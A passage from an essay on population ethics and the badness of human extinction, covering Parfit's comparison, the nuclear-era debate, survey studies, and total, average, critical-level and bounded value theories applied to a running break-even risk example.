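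The running example shows how much the disagreement depends on merely possible people. Present people would lose 316.8 billion years of life in a 99% catastrophe, and another 3.2 billion if the remaining 80 million were killed too. If only these losses count, the step from peace to the 99% catastrophe is 99 times as large as the step from there to extinction. But killing the last 80 million would also prevent a trillion later lives, or 80,000 billion years of life. If those years count fully, the step to extinction is about 250 times as large as the first. Anyone who gives a merely possible person more than about 1/255 of a present person's weight should agree with Parfit that the step to extinction is larger.

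This assumes that the survivors recover. If they have only an even chance of leaving a trillion descendants, the 99% catastrophe destroys half of the expected later lives, and killing the survivors destroys the other half. The first step is then worse, as Parfit expected most people to say, because it kills far more people. So his own ranking holds only if the survivors are more likely than not to recover, however much weight we give merely possible people.

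### Unborn generations in the nuclear debate

When Parfit wrote, scientists and journalists were already discussing extinction by nuclear war. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces the discussion back to the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, in which prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In February 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell published a series of articles on the subject in *The New Yorker*. *The End of the Future* (McMahan, 1982), a review of the book that followed, credited the articles with much of the inspiration for the American campaign against the arms race.

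Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, distinguished the deaths of everyone alive from the "second death," the extinction of the species. He illustrated the difference with two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who may eventually repopulate the Earth. In the other, a chemical sterilizes every human being but does no other harm, so humanity dies out without anyone dying early.

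Schell thought the loss of all later generations was in a sense even greater than the deaths, but he found it hard to name a victim. He wondered who the crime was committed against and whether we should picture the unborn waiting in line for life. New Statesman (2020) raises the non-identity problem against similar talk of harming future generations in environmental debates. Schell instead looked for the meaning of extinction in what the living share. Borrowing an idea from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, he said extinction would destroy the "common world" of institutions, art and knowledge that existed before each of us and would otherwise outlast us.

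His rule for decisions was much stricter than this account of the loss requires. Schell argued that the stake in extinction is, humanly speaking, infinite, and that a fraction of infinity is still infinite, so we should treat a possible extinction as though it were certain. In the break-even formula, an infinite L gives a break-even risk of zero, whatever the benefit. But every policy may carry some risk of extinction. Schell himself pointed out that if all nations destroyed their nuclear weapons, they could rebuild them within months, because they would still know how. If disarmament and deterrence both leave some chance of an infinite loss, his rule gives no reason to prefer the smaller chance.

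The astronomer Carl Sagan put a finite number on the loss. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, was explaining new research on how smoke and dust from a nuclear war could chill the planet. Some people had told him that killing everyone was only about ten times as bad as killing several hundred million. He replied that counting only the war's dead conceals most of the loss. If the population stayed constant, people lived about 100 years, and humanity lasted ten million years, a typical span for a successful species, some 500 trillion people were yet to come. With a population of about five billion, the calculation is

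5 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ / 10² = 5 × 10¹⁴ people

Sagan's figure is a million times the toll of a war that killed 500 million. If we replace the trillion in the running example with his figure and give later people full weight, the break-even risk falls to about two in a million. Sagan also counted culture, science, the evolutionary history of the planet and the significance of our ancestors' lives among the potential losses.

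Philosophers took up this question in the debate over nuclear deterrence. In *Deterrence, Utility, and Rational Choice* (1980), Gregory Kavka proposed that when every option might end in disaster and nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, a government should, under certain conditions, choose the option least likely to end in disaster, even if that disaster would be the worse one. On this reasoning, the United States could keep its nuclear weapons if Soviet domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence.

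Such a rule is easiest to accept when the two disasters are similar in size. Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence carries a 2% chance of extinction and disarmament a 20% chance of Soviet domination. In expected value, deterrence is better only if extinction is less than ten times as bad as domination. Someone who counts only the living might think it is. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, held that it matters considerably more that later generations exist than that they escape Soviet rule if they do. If he is right, a small chance of extinction could outweigh a much larger chance of domination.

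Schell's remedy, replacing sovereign states with a world government, met with less sympathy than his warning. The sociologist Dennis Wrong (1983) described the proposal in his review and remarked drily on the book's long list of "certified sages". Someone can agree with Schell about what extinction would destroy and still think that a world government would not prevent it.

### Equivalence and further-loss views

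Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, names the two sides of Parfit's disagreement. Going Extinct is the process by which humanity ends, and Being Extinct is the condition that follows. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in Going Extinct, while further-loss views hold that Being Extinct can also be bad. Torres, who holds an equivalence view, compares this to the difference between fearing the pain of dying and dreading no longer existing.

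The two views disagree most clearly about extinction in which nobody suffers. If everyone freely decided not to have children, an equivalence theorist would find nothing bad about the end of the species. Jan Narveson therefore concluded that we have no duty to keep humanity going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argued that if extinction had no involuntary bad effects on existing people, they could not reasonably reject a principle allowing it. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick disagreed. He saw nothing obviously wrong with individual celibacy, but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes."

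Philosophers also dispute what contractualism implies. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2020) draws on Parfit's later work to answer the contractualist and person-affecting arguments for thinking extinction less wrong than it seems. Parfit's last essay, which he left unfinished in 2017, discusses optimists who think most lives are worth living but would deny that the end of human history is bad, because they believe that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for nobody. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes an antinatalist position that goes further, on which extinction is better than survival even if everyone who would have lived would have been happy.

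An equivalence view can still treat Schell's sterilization case as harmful. The living would lose the chance to have children, and the last of them would grow old with no younger people to care for them. Suppose that a failed launch sterilized everyone instead of killing them, and that each person considered this as bad as losing four years of life. Present people would lose 32 billion years, and the break-even risk counting only them would be 80 / (80 + 32), or about 71%. If we also counted the trillion later people at full weight, it would be about 0.1%, as it was when the failed launch killed everyone. Whether we count later people therefore makes an even bigger difference for a sterilizing disaster than for a deadly one.

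### How large would a further loss have to be?

Torres pictures the badness of a disaster rising steadily with the number of deaths. When the last person dies, it stops rising on an equivalence view and leaps upward on a further-loss view. The height of the leap determines how much the further loss matters to a go or no-go rule. Let F be the further loss, measured in billions of years of life so that we can compare it with the deaths. If F does not come from counting later people, we can set w to 0, and the break-even risk in the running example becomes

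80 / (400 + F)

Everyone alive would lose 320 billion years in a failed launch, so that is a convenient unit for F.

| Further loss compared with the years lost by everyone alive | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Equal | 11% |
| 10 times as large | 2.2% |
| 100 times as large | 0.25% |
| 250 times as large | 0.1% |

The last row gives the same result as counting a trillion later people in full. But a fixed loss doesn't change with estimates of how many people will live later. If that number is 10¹⁷ instead of a trillion, counting them all lowers the break-even risk to one in a hundred million, while a fixed loss 250 times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive leaves it at 0.1%. To match that lower risk, the fixed loss would have to be 25 million times as bad as those deaths.

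Parfit can be right about which step is larger even if F is relatively small. In his 99% case, the step to extinction is larger once F exceeds 313.6 billion years, slightly less than what everyone alive would lose by dying. The break-even risk is then still about 11%. It falls by orders of magnitude only if we accept his stronger claim that the difference is very much greater. Someone who wants to explain the further loss without counting merely possible people must therefore explain both why it exists and why it is so large.

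### Do our projects need successors?

Lit Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* finds it somewhat cold to measure extinction by the well-being of people who would never exist, and looks for a reason extinction is bad that concerns people who already do. Samuel Scheffler offers one in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where humanity has become infertile. Scheffler expects many people in such worlds would lose interest in what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in starting work that would take decades to help anyone. Scheffler concludes that our ability to value much of what we do depends on confidence that other people will live after us.

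If he is right, extinction harms present people in a way that a count of expected deaths leaves out. A researcher killed in a catastrophe that kills 99% of people may leave notes that a survivor can use, but if everyone dies, no one will be left to use them. Schell's idea of a common world supports a similar point, since shared enterprises get much of their meaning from being passed on. The argument depends only on what living people care about, so it does not require any claims on behalf of the unborn.

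The strongest objection is that this account makes the badness of extinction depend on our attitudes. If people stopped caring about what happens after their deaths, the loss Scheffler describes would disappear, but it is hard to believe that their indifference would make extinction acceptable. It is also unclear how stable the reaction would be. Most educated people already know that humanity will not last forever, and they still plant trees and train students. Scheffler could reply that only a distant end leaves their projects time to succeed. That is plausible, but it suggests that our projects need only a few more generations, not a billion more years.

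The loss is finite in any case, because present people bear all of it. Suppose that a failed launch took away everyone's remaining years and also made the years they had already lived, about 30 each, worthless. This is far more than Scheffler claims. F would then be 240 billion years and the break-even risk would be 12.5%, compared with 20% if the years already lived kept their value. His argument makes more difference in the sterilization case, where people would live for decades knowing that nobody would follow them. If those decades lost half their value, present people would lose 160 billion years instead of 32 billion, and the break-even risk would fall from 71% to 33%. None of these figures would change if humanity's expected future became a thousand times longer.

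### Does humanity have value in itself?

Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity, as a species, is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to preserve it is the fitting response to this value. People often think about languages and animal species this way. Someone can mourn the last speaker of a language without believing that the world should contain as many speakers as possible. Similarly, Frick can hold that we have reason to preserve humanity but no reason to create a particular happy person.

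Torres describes several related proposals. One is that human beings may be the only moral agents who will ever exist, so if they went extinct, no one would ever again choose between right and wrong. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that our capacity for responsibility is morality's only known basis in the physical world, and concluded that we must never act in ways that make life with this capacity impossible. Another proposal is that extinction would leave human projects unfinished, such as the search for a complete scientific theory of the universe. Coghlan extends Parfit's list of achievements to law, architecture, medicine and literature, and adds that our capacity to care morally for one another makes human life special even if none of these fields advances any further.

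All of these face an objection that Coghlan attributes to the utilitarian R. M. Hare. Hare called such values "mere ideals," which nobody can defend objectively, and thought that things are good only because they are good for beings with interests and preferences. If no one remains to miss humanity, it is unclear who is worse off without it. Frick can answer that not all value is value for someone. But humanity's existence consists in the existence of individual people, and it would be strange for humanity to matter so much if we had no reason at all to create any individual person. The proposal also seems to value the wrong thing. A few thousand people on one island would keep the species in existence, so if only survival mattered, nothing would be lost if humanity shrank to that number and stayed there.

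How far this proposal moves the break-even risk depends on whether extinction is a single loss or a loss that grows with the length of the future. If it is a single loss, like the end of the shared history that Kent valued, F has a fixed size, however many people would have lived. If each additional century of human existence adds value, F grows with the number of centuries lost, even though we never count individual lives. Suppose each century is worth a billion years of life, only about an eight-hundredth of the years that eight billion people live in a century. The trillion later people in the running example correspond to 100 centuries, so F would be 100 billion years and the break-even risk 16%. For a future of a billion years, F would be 10 million billion years and the break-even risk about eight in a million.

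We can therefore make the tolerable risk extremely small without giving merely possible people any weight, but this requires claiming that humanity's ten-thousandth century adds as much value as its next one. That claim is more plausible for some goods than for others. Once a complete theory of physics exists, more centuries would add nothing to it. Coghlan wonders whether art could ever surpass Bach and Shakespeare. If the greatest works already exist, later ones may add little or nothing to the value of art. Moral agency is easier to value in every century, but then we need a reason to care how long it lasts that does not come from the agents' own lives.

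### Debts to the dead

Extinction might also wrong people who have already died. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* argues that allowing extinction would betray the many earlier generations who worked in the trust that later ones would benefit. It quotes the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those still to be born. Sagan's remark about the significance of our ancestors' lives suggests a similar view.

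Because the dead were real people with actual hopes, the argument avoids the puzzle of harming someone who never exists. But it isn't clear how far their hopes can bind us. Our ancestors wanted many things that we feel free to reject, including the survival of particular dynasties and religions. Most of what they built has also already served the descendants they had in mind. If a medieval mason wanted his cathedral to stand for his grandchildren, it has done so and has outlasted them by centuries. A duty to keep humanity going forever would require much more of us than he did for us.

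If Burke's partnership includes everyone still to be born, and extinction wrongs them as partners, then merely possible people count after all. The argument avoids this only if the debt is owed to the dead alone. About 100 billion people have lived and died. If extinction wronged each of them as much as the loss of one year of life, F would be 100 billion years and the break-even risk 16%. At ten years each, the break-even risk would be about 6%. The number of dead grows over time, but it does not depend on how many people would have lived later. Even at a whole 80-year life each, the break-even risk would be about 1%, ten times the level we reach by counting a trillion later people in full.

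### Public judgements of Parfit's comparison

Parfit guessed how most people would compare his three outcomes, and psychologists have since asked people a version of his question. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked participants to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference was greater, and the researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad."

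In the main study, researchers randomly assigned 1,251 British adults to five conditions. The control condition described only the three outcomes. One variation replaced the world's people with its zebras, and another replaced death with sterilization, much as in Schell's example. In a third, the researchers reminded participants that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future. In the last, they told participants that survivors would have a very long future, better than today in every way. The researchers repeated the study with 855 Americans and ran two of the conditions with 196 Oxford students. They also tested 71 people, recruited through effective altruism and existential-risk groups, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share of each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

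| Condition | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's guess was right for the control condition in all three samples outside the existential-risk group. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra and sterilization results fit the first part of this explanation, because both conditions give participants less death and suffering to dwell on. The sterilization evidence is weaker, because the increase over the control condition was not statistically significant among Americans. The reminder's effect fits the second part, though the reminder may have worked partly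 by supplying information. Participants in the control condition could reasonably have doubted that a civilization would recover from losing 80% of its people, and anyone who thinks recovery unlikely should see the greater difference between no catastrophe and an 80% loss, as most of them did.

All these percentages leave out people who ranked the three outcomes in another order. That hardly matters for the British control group, where 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, but only 65 of 99 Oxford students gave it. The existential-risk group was small, and its members had already chosen to make the problem their main cause. Their answers therefore show that the question identifies people with that commitment, not that reflection leads to it. The public samples provide slightly better evidence about reflection, since people in them who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking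 were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

It is harder to tell whether participants gave merely possible people any weight. The version with the very good future produced the largest shift, but participants given that version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so they may have been responding to either loss. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint. Agreement was only weakly correlated with calling extinction bad (0.22). Expecting a better future was more strongly correlated with calling extinction bad (0.51).

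The answers also don't show how large any further loss is. In the running example, with recovery certain, someone who finds the step from 80% to 100% greater must think that F exceeds 192 billion years. That puts the break-even risk below 13.5%, but it could be 13% or one in a billion. We learn more from the majority answer in the control condition, which puts F below 192 billion years and the break-even risk between 13.5% and 20%. Few participants can have had such calculations in mind, and many would probably refuse a 15% chance of killing everyone to gain ten extra years of life.

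Schubert and colleagues carried out these replications themselves. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues returned to the subject in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), but did not repeat Parfit's comparison. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, between 66% and 70% of participants called extinction within the next century bad. The figure in the 2019 survey was 78%, but that question did not offer "neither good nor bad" as an answer, so the difference may not reflect a change of opinion. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. On average, they considered extinction bad even if it involved no suffering. This is difficult to explain on an equivalence view unless they were thinking of the early deaths.

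Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in an American sample and 40% in the Chinese one. In a later experiment with 1,000 Americans, the median was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among those who had first considered the same question for a city of one million people, even though this gave them no new information about extinction or how many people might live in the future.

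## Which theories count lives that never begin, and by how much?

Many philosophers are more willing than the public to say that a happy new life makes the world better. On an impersonal view, a life that never begins can be a loss even though nobody suffers it. Impersonal views differ on how large that loss is, and a few versions imply that it is a gain.

### The argument for counting

The usual argument runs as follows:

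1. A good life is good for the person who lives it.
2. It does not matter, in itself, when that person lives.
3. Therefore, other things being equal, a future without good lives is worse than a future with them.

Few people would deny that a good life is good for whoever lives it, and most philosophers accept that a headache in 2200 will hurt as much as one today. Someone could agree with both statements and still reject the conclusion because, as with the radiation board's guidelines, giving people equal weight whenever they live does not settle how to treat those who are never born. The argument also needs the premise that Parfit (2016) calls the Simple View in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*: if a person's life is worth living, that person's existence is good in itself and makes the world in one way better.

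Whether the Simple View follows from the first premise depends on what we compare a good life with. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, lists three standards that philosophers have used: nonexistence, a life that stays at a neutral level throughout, and a life with no good or bad features. Take Linda, whose parents never met. If the standard is a neutral or featureless life, calling her life good means that it would have been better for her than such a life. That may be true, but it doesn't compare her life with a world without her. If the standard is nonexistence, the premise already assumes that existing would have been better for her than never existing, and a critic can reply that nothing is worse for Linda in a world where she never exists.

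Supporters of the Simple View therefore need to show that one outcome can be better than another without being better for anyone. Greaves describes a choice between two futures with equally many people, none of whom would exist in both. Everyone in one future has a blissful life, and everyone in the other has a hellish one. The blissful future is clearly better, although nobody in the hellish one would have been better off if we had chosen differently. This is a strong reason to think that outcomes can be better impersonally, but it shows only that good lives are better than bad ones, not better than none. Someone who cares only about the average quality of life would also choose the blissful future, and could still deny that adding good lives always improves the world.

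A closer parallel to extinction is a case where extra people come into existence, are glad to be alive and harm nobody. Greaves finds it puzzling, at least at first sight, that their existence could make the world worse. To conclude that it makes the world better, we must add that more of a good thing is normally better. A sceptic will answer that more of a good thing is better only when someone would otherwise go without it. Probably only a judgement about the cases themselves could settle this disagreement. The argument is a reason to count lives that never begin, but not a conclusive one, and it doesn't establish how much they count. The rival idea that adding happy people is neither good nor bad also has difficulties.

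### The total view and the repugnant conclusion

On total utilitarianism, the value V of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where w₁ is the first person's welfare and n is the number of people who ever live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes Henry Sidgwick rejecting the alternative of making average happiness as high as possible. In the running example, this amounts to giving merely possible people full weight, so each later life that never begins is a loss of 80 years and the break-even risk is about 0.1%.

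The best-known objection to this view is that it implies the repugnant conclusion that, for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a larger population that is better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit imagined that the only good things in such lives might be muzak and potatoes.

Parfit rejected the repugnant conclusion, which is about two populated futures. He denied that any number of much poorer lives could be better than many lives of high quality. Whether a future of good lives is better than no future at all is a different question. On that question, he held that each additional good life adds value and that this value has no upper limit. If the trillion later people in the running example would live about as well as we do, his position gives no reason to count them for less.

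The repugnant conclusion does matter for extinction if later lives would contain little good. Suppose 10¹⁷ people will live later, each with a life containing only as much good as one ordinary hour. Together, their lives would contain as much good as about 11,400 billion years of ordinary life, and the break-even risk would fall from 20% to about 0.7%. Losing that good would outweigh the deaths of eight billion people 35 times over. Anyone who finds the repugnant conclusion unacceptable should object to this result too.

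The repugnant conclusion is hard to avoid without giving up something else that seems obvious. If enough extra people can always make up for a slight fall in everyone's quality of life, a long series of slight falls leads from excellent lives to barely tolerable ones. Parfit answered that neighbouring populations in the series are only roughly equal in value, and that rough equality does not carry over from one end of a long series to the other. Other philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, have defended the repugnant conclusion. Greaves notes that every existing proof that no theory can satisfy all our intuitions about population assumes that this conclusion, or a close relative of it, is false. Accepting it is therefore a way to reject all of these proofs.

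### How large the count can become

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) is the classic statement of what the total view implies about the far future. Bostrom supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars and that each could support 10¹⁰ people, for a total of 10²³ people at a time. If a life lasts about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster prevents more than 10¹³ potential lives.

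His larger figure assumes that computers can run conscious minds. Suppose that advanced technology could extract 10⁴² operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. Then

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ lives per century

or roughly 10²⁹ for every second of delay.

Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian should give reducing the risk of catastrophe priority over developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay in settling them wastes at most about a billionth of what they offer, while a catastrophe that prevented settlement would waste all of it. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from never expanding, or from expanding badly, which Bostrom considered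 more important than the loss from delay.

His argument requires that a person's welfare not count for less because many other people are happy or because it comes later, although he thinks both conditions could be relaxed somewhat. He points out that speed would matter much more on a person-affecting view, because people alive today die while they wait.

With just one century of Bostrom's smaller figure, the running example has 10²³ later people instead of a trillion, and the break-even risk falls to 10⁻¹⁴. With 10³⁸ people it is 10⁻²⁹. Both results assume that humanity would settle the stars without the launch. If instead only a successful launch makes settlement possible, and there would otherwise be a trillion later people, the 10²³ lives are part of the gain from launching. Launching is then better than never launching unless the chance of survival is below about one in a hundred billion.

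The total view can favour a gamble that will almost certainly cause extinction, which is a more serious problem for it as a guide to extinction risk than the repugnant conclusion. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-term future, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free, peaceful and wonderfully happy lives. It then considers giving this up for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. On the total view, the gamble is worth taking if the better future contains more than a thousand times as much welfare. Philosophers call this kind of implication fanaticism. Bostrom's point about delay doesn't help if people must take the gamble or give it up for good, because it applies only when they can wait and reduce the risk.

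A theory that counts later lives in full can also favor accepting some risk of extinction. In another of Forethought's cases, a world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but make civilization permanently 5% less valuable. If a future without that government is worth 100, refusing it is worth 99 on average and accepting it is worth 95.

### Critical-level and critical-range views

One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to require more of a life before it adds value. A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount, α, from each person's welfare before adding up:

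V = (w₁ − α) + (w₂ − α) + … + (wₙ − α)

A later life of 80 years now counts for 80 − α. Present people exist whatever happens, so the subtraction makes no difference to what they stand to gain or lose. With amounts in billions of years, the break-even risk in the running example is

80 / (400 + 1,000 × (80 − α))

| Critical level (years) | Value of each later life (years) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
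| 0 (the total view) | 80 | 0.1% |
| 40 | 40 | 0.2% |
| 72 | 8 | 0.95% |
| 79 | 1 | 5.7% |
| 80 | 0 | 20% |
| 81 | −1 | None: launching is better even if it is certain to kill everyone |

A critical level at half of a later life's welfare only doubles the break-even risk. That risk changes far more when the critical level is close to later people's welfare. Once the critical level exceeds their 80 years of welfare by about four months, the supposed harm of a trillion good lives outweighs the deaths of everyone alive.

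The bottom row has the same source as the sadistic conclusion, the standard objection to these views. Thornley compares one person at welfare level 5 with three people at level 2. With a critical level of 4, the one person contributes a value of 1 and the three people together contribute −6, although all three have good lives. Adding enough people like these three is therefore worse than adding any given population of people in agony. Parfit thought the name "sadistic" was unfair, because people who hold this view would regret those good lives, not enjoy them. But he added, "I cannot see how this view could be true."

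The sadistic conclusion compares adding good lives with adding terrible ones, and extinction adds neither. But critical-level theories lead to that conclusion because they allow a life to be good for the person who lives it and still make the world worse, and this feature does matter for extinction. If the critical level were low, the bottom row of the table would apply only if later lives turned out badly. But, as Greaves explains, a low level brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, because huge numbers of people just above it can still be better than a smaller number with excellent lives. A sharp boundary is also implausible in itself. Thornley points out that one hangnail's worth of extra pain could determine whether a long and eventful life improves the world.

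Critical-range views replace the single level with a range. John Broome, Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz have defended versions of this idea. One outcome is at least as good as another only if it has at least as much value at every critical level in the range. If each outcome has more value at some levels, neither is better, and they are not equally good. A life that never begins then has no single value. If the range runs from 0 to 40 years, an 80-year life counts for anything between 40 and 80 years.

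To apply this to a gamble, we can calculate the break-even risk at each level in the range. For a range from 0 to 40 years, launching is better if the risk is below 0.1%, worse if it is above 0.2%, and neither better nor worse in between. For a range from 0 to 80 years, this undecided zone stretches from 0.1% to 20%, so a go or no-go rule needs a default. With this wider range, the limit is 0.1% if a launch must be shown to be better, and 20% if it may go ahead unless it is shown to be worse. The choice of default then matters as much as the choice between counting later people fully and ignoring them.

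Broome identified another problem, which Thornley calls greedy neutrality. Lives inside the range can cancel out real harms, even though they are supposed to make the world neither better nor worse. Thornley starts with one person at level 20 and a range from 0 to 4. Lowering that person to 19 and adding someone at level 2 gives an outcome that is not worse, and we can repeat the step until the original person has an extremely bad life. In the running example, if the range extends from 0 to 81 years, keeping everyone alive and having a trillion descendants is not better than killing everyone now. Unlike the repugnant conclusion, this problem arises directly in decisions about extinction.

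### The average view

On average utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives:

V = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

The dead now affect the answer. Suppose the roughly 100 billion people who have died lived 40 years on average. Today's eight billion people have lived about 30 years each and will live 40 more without a launch, or 50 more if it succeeds.

| Outcome | Total years (billions) | People (billions) | Average |
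|---|---|---|---|
| No launch | 84,560 | 1,108 | 76.32 |
| Launch succeeds | 84,640 | 1,108 | 76.39 |
| Launch kills everyone | 4,240 | 108 | 39.26 |

Success raises the average by 0.07 years and catastrophe lowers it by 37, so the break-even risk is about 0.19%. The critical-level formula gives exactly the same risk when the critical level is 39.26 years, the average if everyone dies. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove more generally that when enough people exist whom a decision cannot affect, the average view ranks the options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at those people's average welfare.

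A life that never begins is therefore a loss on the average view only if it would have been better than the average life so far. If past people had also averaged 80 years, the break-even risk would be about 2%. If, in addition, later people could expect only 75 years, their existence would lower the overall average to 75.4, while killing everyone now would leave it at 76.3. On the average view, extinction would then be an improvement, even though every life it prevented would have been good.

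Later people will probably live better than medieval peasants did, so the average view will usually give us a reason to avoid extinction. But on this view, how bad extinction is depends on how well people lived thousands of years ago, which seems irrelevant. It may also depend on animals. Tarsney and Thomas note that trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects have recently been alive at any one time. If they belong in the average and their welfare is close to zero, average welfare so far is also close to zero, and the break-even risk is close to the total view's 0.1%.

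The size of the future matters even on the average view, because a successful launch benefits only the eight billion people alive now, and the more people there are later, the less those benefits raise the average. With 10¹⁷ later lives of 80 years, the break-even risk on the average view is about two in a hundred million, only twice what it is on the total view. Tarsney and Thomas give an example that suggests size is unimportant, in which raising ten billion people from welfare level 1 to level 2 gives a better average than adding any number of new people at level 1.5. But in that example the improvement goes to everyone who exists.

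The average view also leads to the sadistic conclusion. Suppose ten people have welfare of 80 each. Adding one person with a miserable life at −10 lowers the average to about 72, while adding ten people with good lives at 60 lowers it to 70, so adding the miserable person is better on this view. Because good lives can lower the average, a future full of them can also be worse than no future, as with critical levels.

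### Views on which extra lives add less

Some philosophers have looked for a compromise between the total and the average. On the variable-value view that Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng proposed,

V = average welfare × g(n)

where g rises with the number of people, but more and more slowly, towards an upper limit. For small populations the view behaves like the total view, and for large ones like the average view. One function with this shape is g(n) = n / (n + 100 billion). With the same assumptions about past people as before, the break-even risk is then about 0.13%, between the total view's 0.1% and the average view's 0.19%. Because the view resembles the average view when the population is large, it also leads to the sadistic conclusion.

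Another approach keeps the total but limits how much it can be worth. Forethought writes this as

V = f(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where f always increases but never passes an upper limit. When there is no risk, this ranks outcomes exactly as the total view does, so the repugnant conclusion remains. The difference appears in gambles. Take f(T) = T / (T + 10,000), with the total T in billions of years. The break-even risk is then about 0.015%, much lower than on the total view. Later lives do add less as their number grows, but so do the ten extra years that success gives present people, because those years come on top of an already large total. The curve works like risk aversion.

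The limit matters more when success could create a huge number of extra lives. On the total view, enough extra lives could justify almost any risk, but with this version of f, no number of them could raise the break-even risk above about 15%. A bounded view can thus avoid fanaticism and still treat extinction as an enormous loss.

Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by philosopher William MacAskill that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, offers a reason for such a limit. It proposes that an experience adds less value when many similar experiences already exist. By default, value grows almost in proportion to welfare until there are very many similar experiences. A trillion varied human lives might well be too few to reach that point, in which case the break-even risk would be close to the total view's 0.1%. If most of Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated lives were near-copies of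 one another, together they would add far less than 10³⁸ times the value of one such life.

Parfit's main objection to views of this kind concerns terrible lives. He thought it indefensible to say that additional suffering matters less as the number of victims grows, but also implausible to apply diminishing value only to good lives. MacAskill treats good and bad experiences alike by default, and concedes that the implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept. The objection matters for extinction risks whenever survival might lead to vast suffering. If the weight of that suffering is limited, a small chance of it can hardly affect a launch decision, however many people would suffer. If the limit applies only to good lives, a tiny chance of enough suffering could make extinction better than survival.

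## Can lives that never begin be left out consistently?

Counting future lives in full can make almost any sacrifice by the living look worthwhile. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) imagines a future containing 10²⁰ flourishing people. If only expected total welfare matters, a one-in-a-billion chance of that future instead of extinction is worth 10¹¹ good lives, more than ten times the number of people alive today. Many people suspect that the mistake is to count a life that never begins as a loss.

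### The argument from the missing victim

The argument for leaving such lives out has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An outcome involves a loss only if somebody is worse off in it than they would otherwise have been.
2. A person who never exists is not worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. Therefore, when a catastrophe prevents people from existing, their absence is not a loss.

The second premise is hard to deny. Being worse off seems to require comparing two conditions of the same person, and someone who never exists isn't in any condition. Linda, whose parents never met, is not bored, lonely or disappointed. Parfit granted in his later work that existing is not better for someone than never existing, although he thought existing could still be good for them.

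The first premise is more vulnerable because it also rules out losses that almost everyone recognizes. Suppose a couple knowingly conceive a child who will suffer terribly throughout a short life. If nobody can be worse off for never existing, it is hard to see how this child can be worse off for existing. The argument would then imply that creating her involves no loss to anyone. Anyone who wants to ignore happy lives that never begin therefore needs to explain why miserable lives are different or find another principle for deciding whose interests count.

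Contractualists exclude lives that never begin by asking who could object to a principle. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatize them psychologically. She argues that only the last two count under contractualism, and that prevented births are excluded because people who never exist cannot reject a principle.

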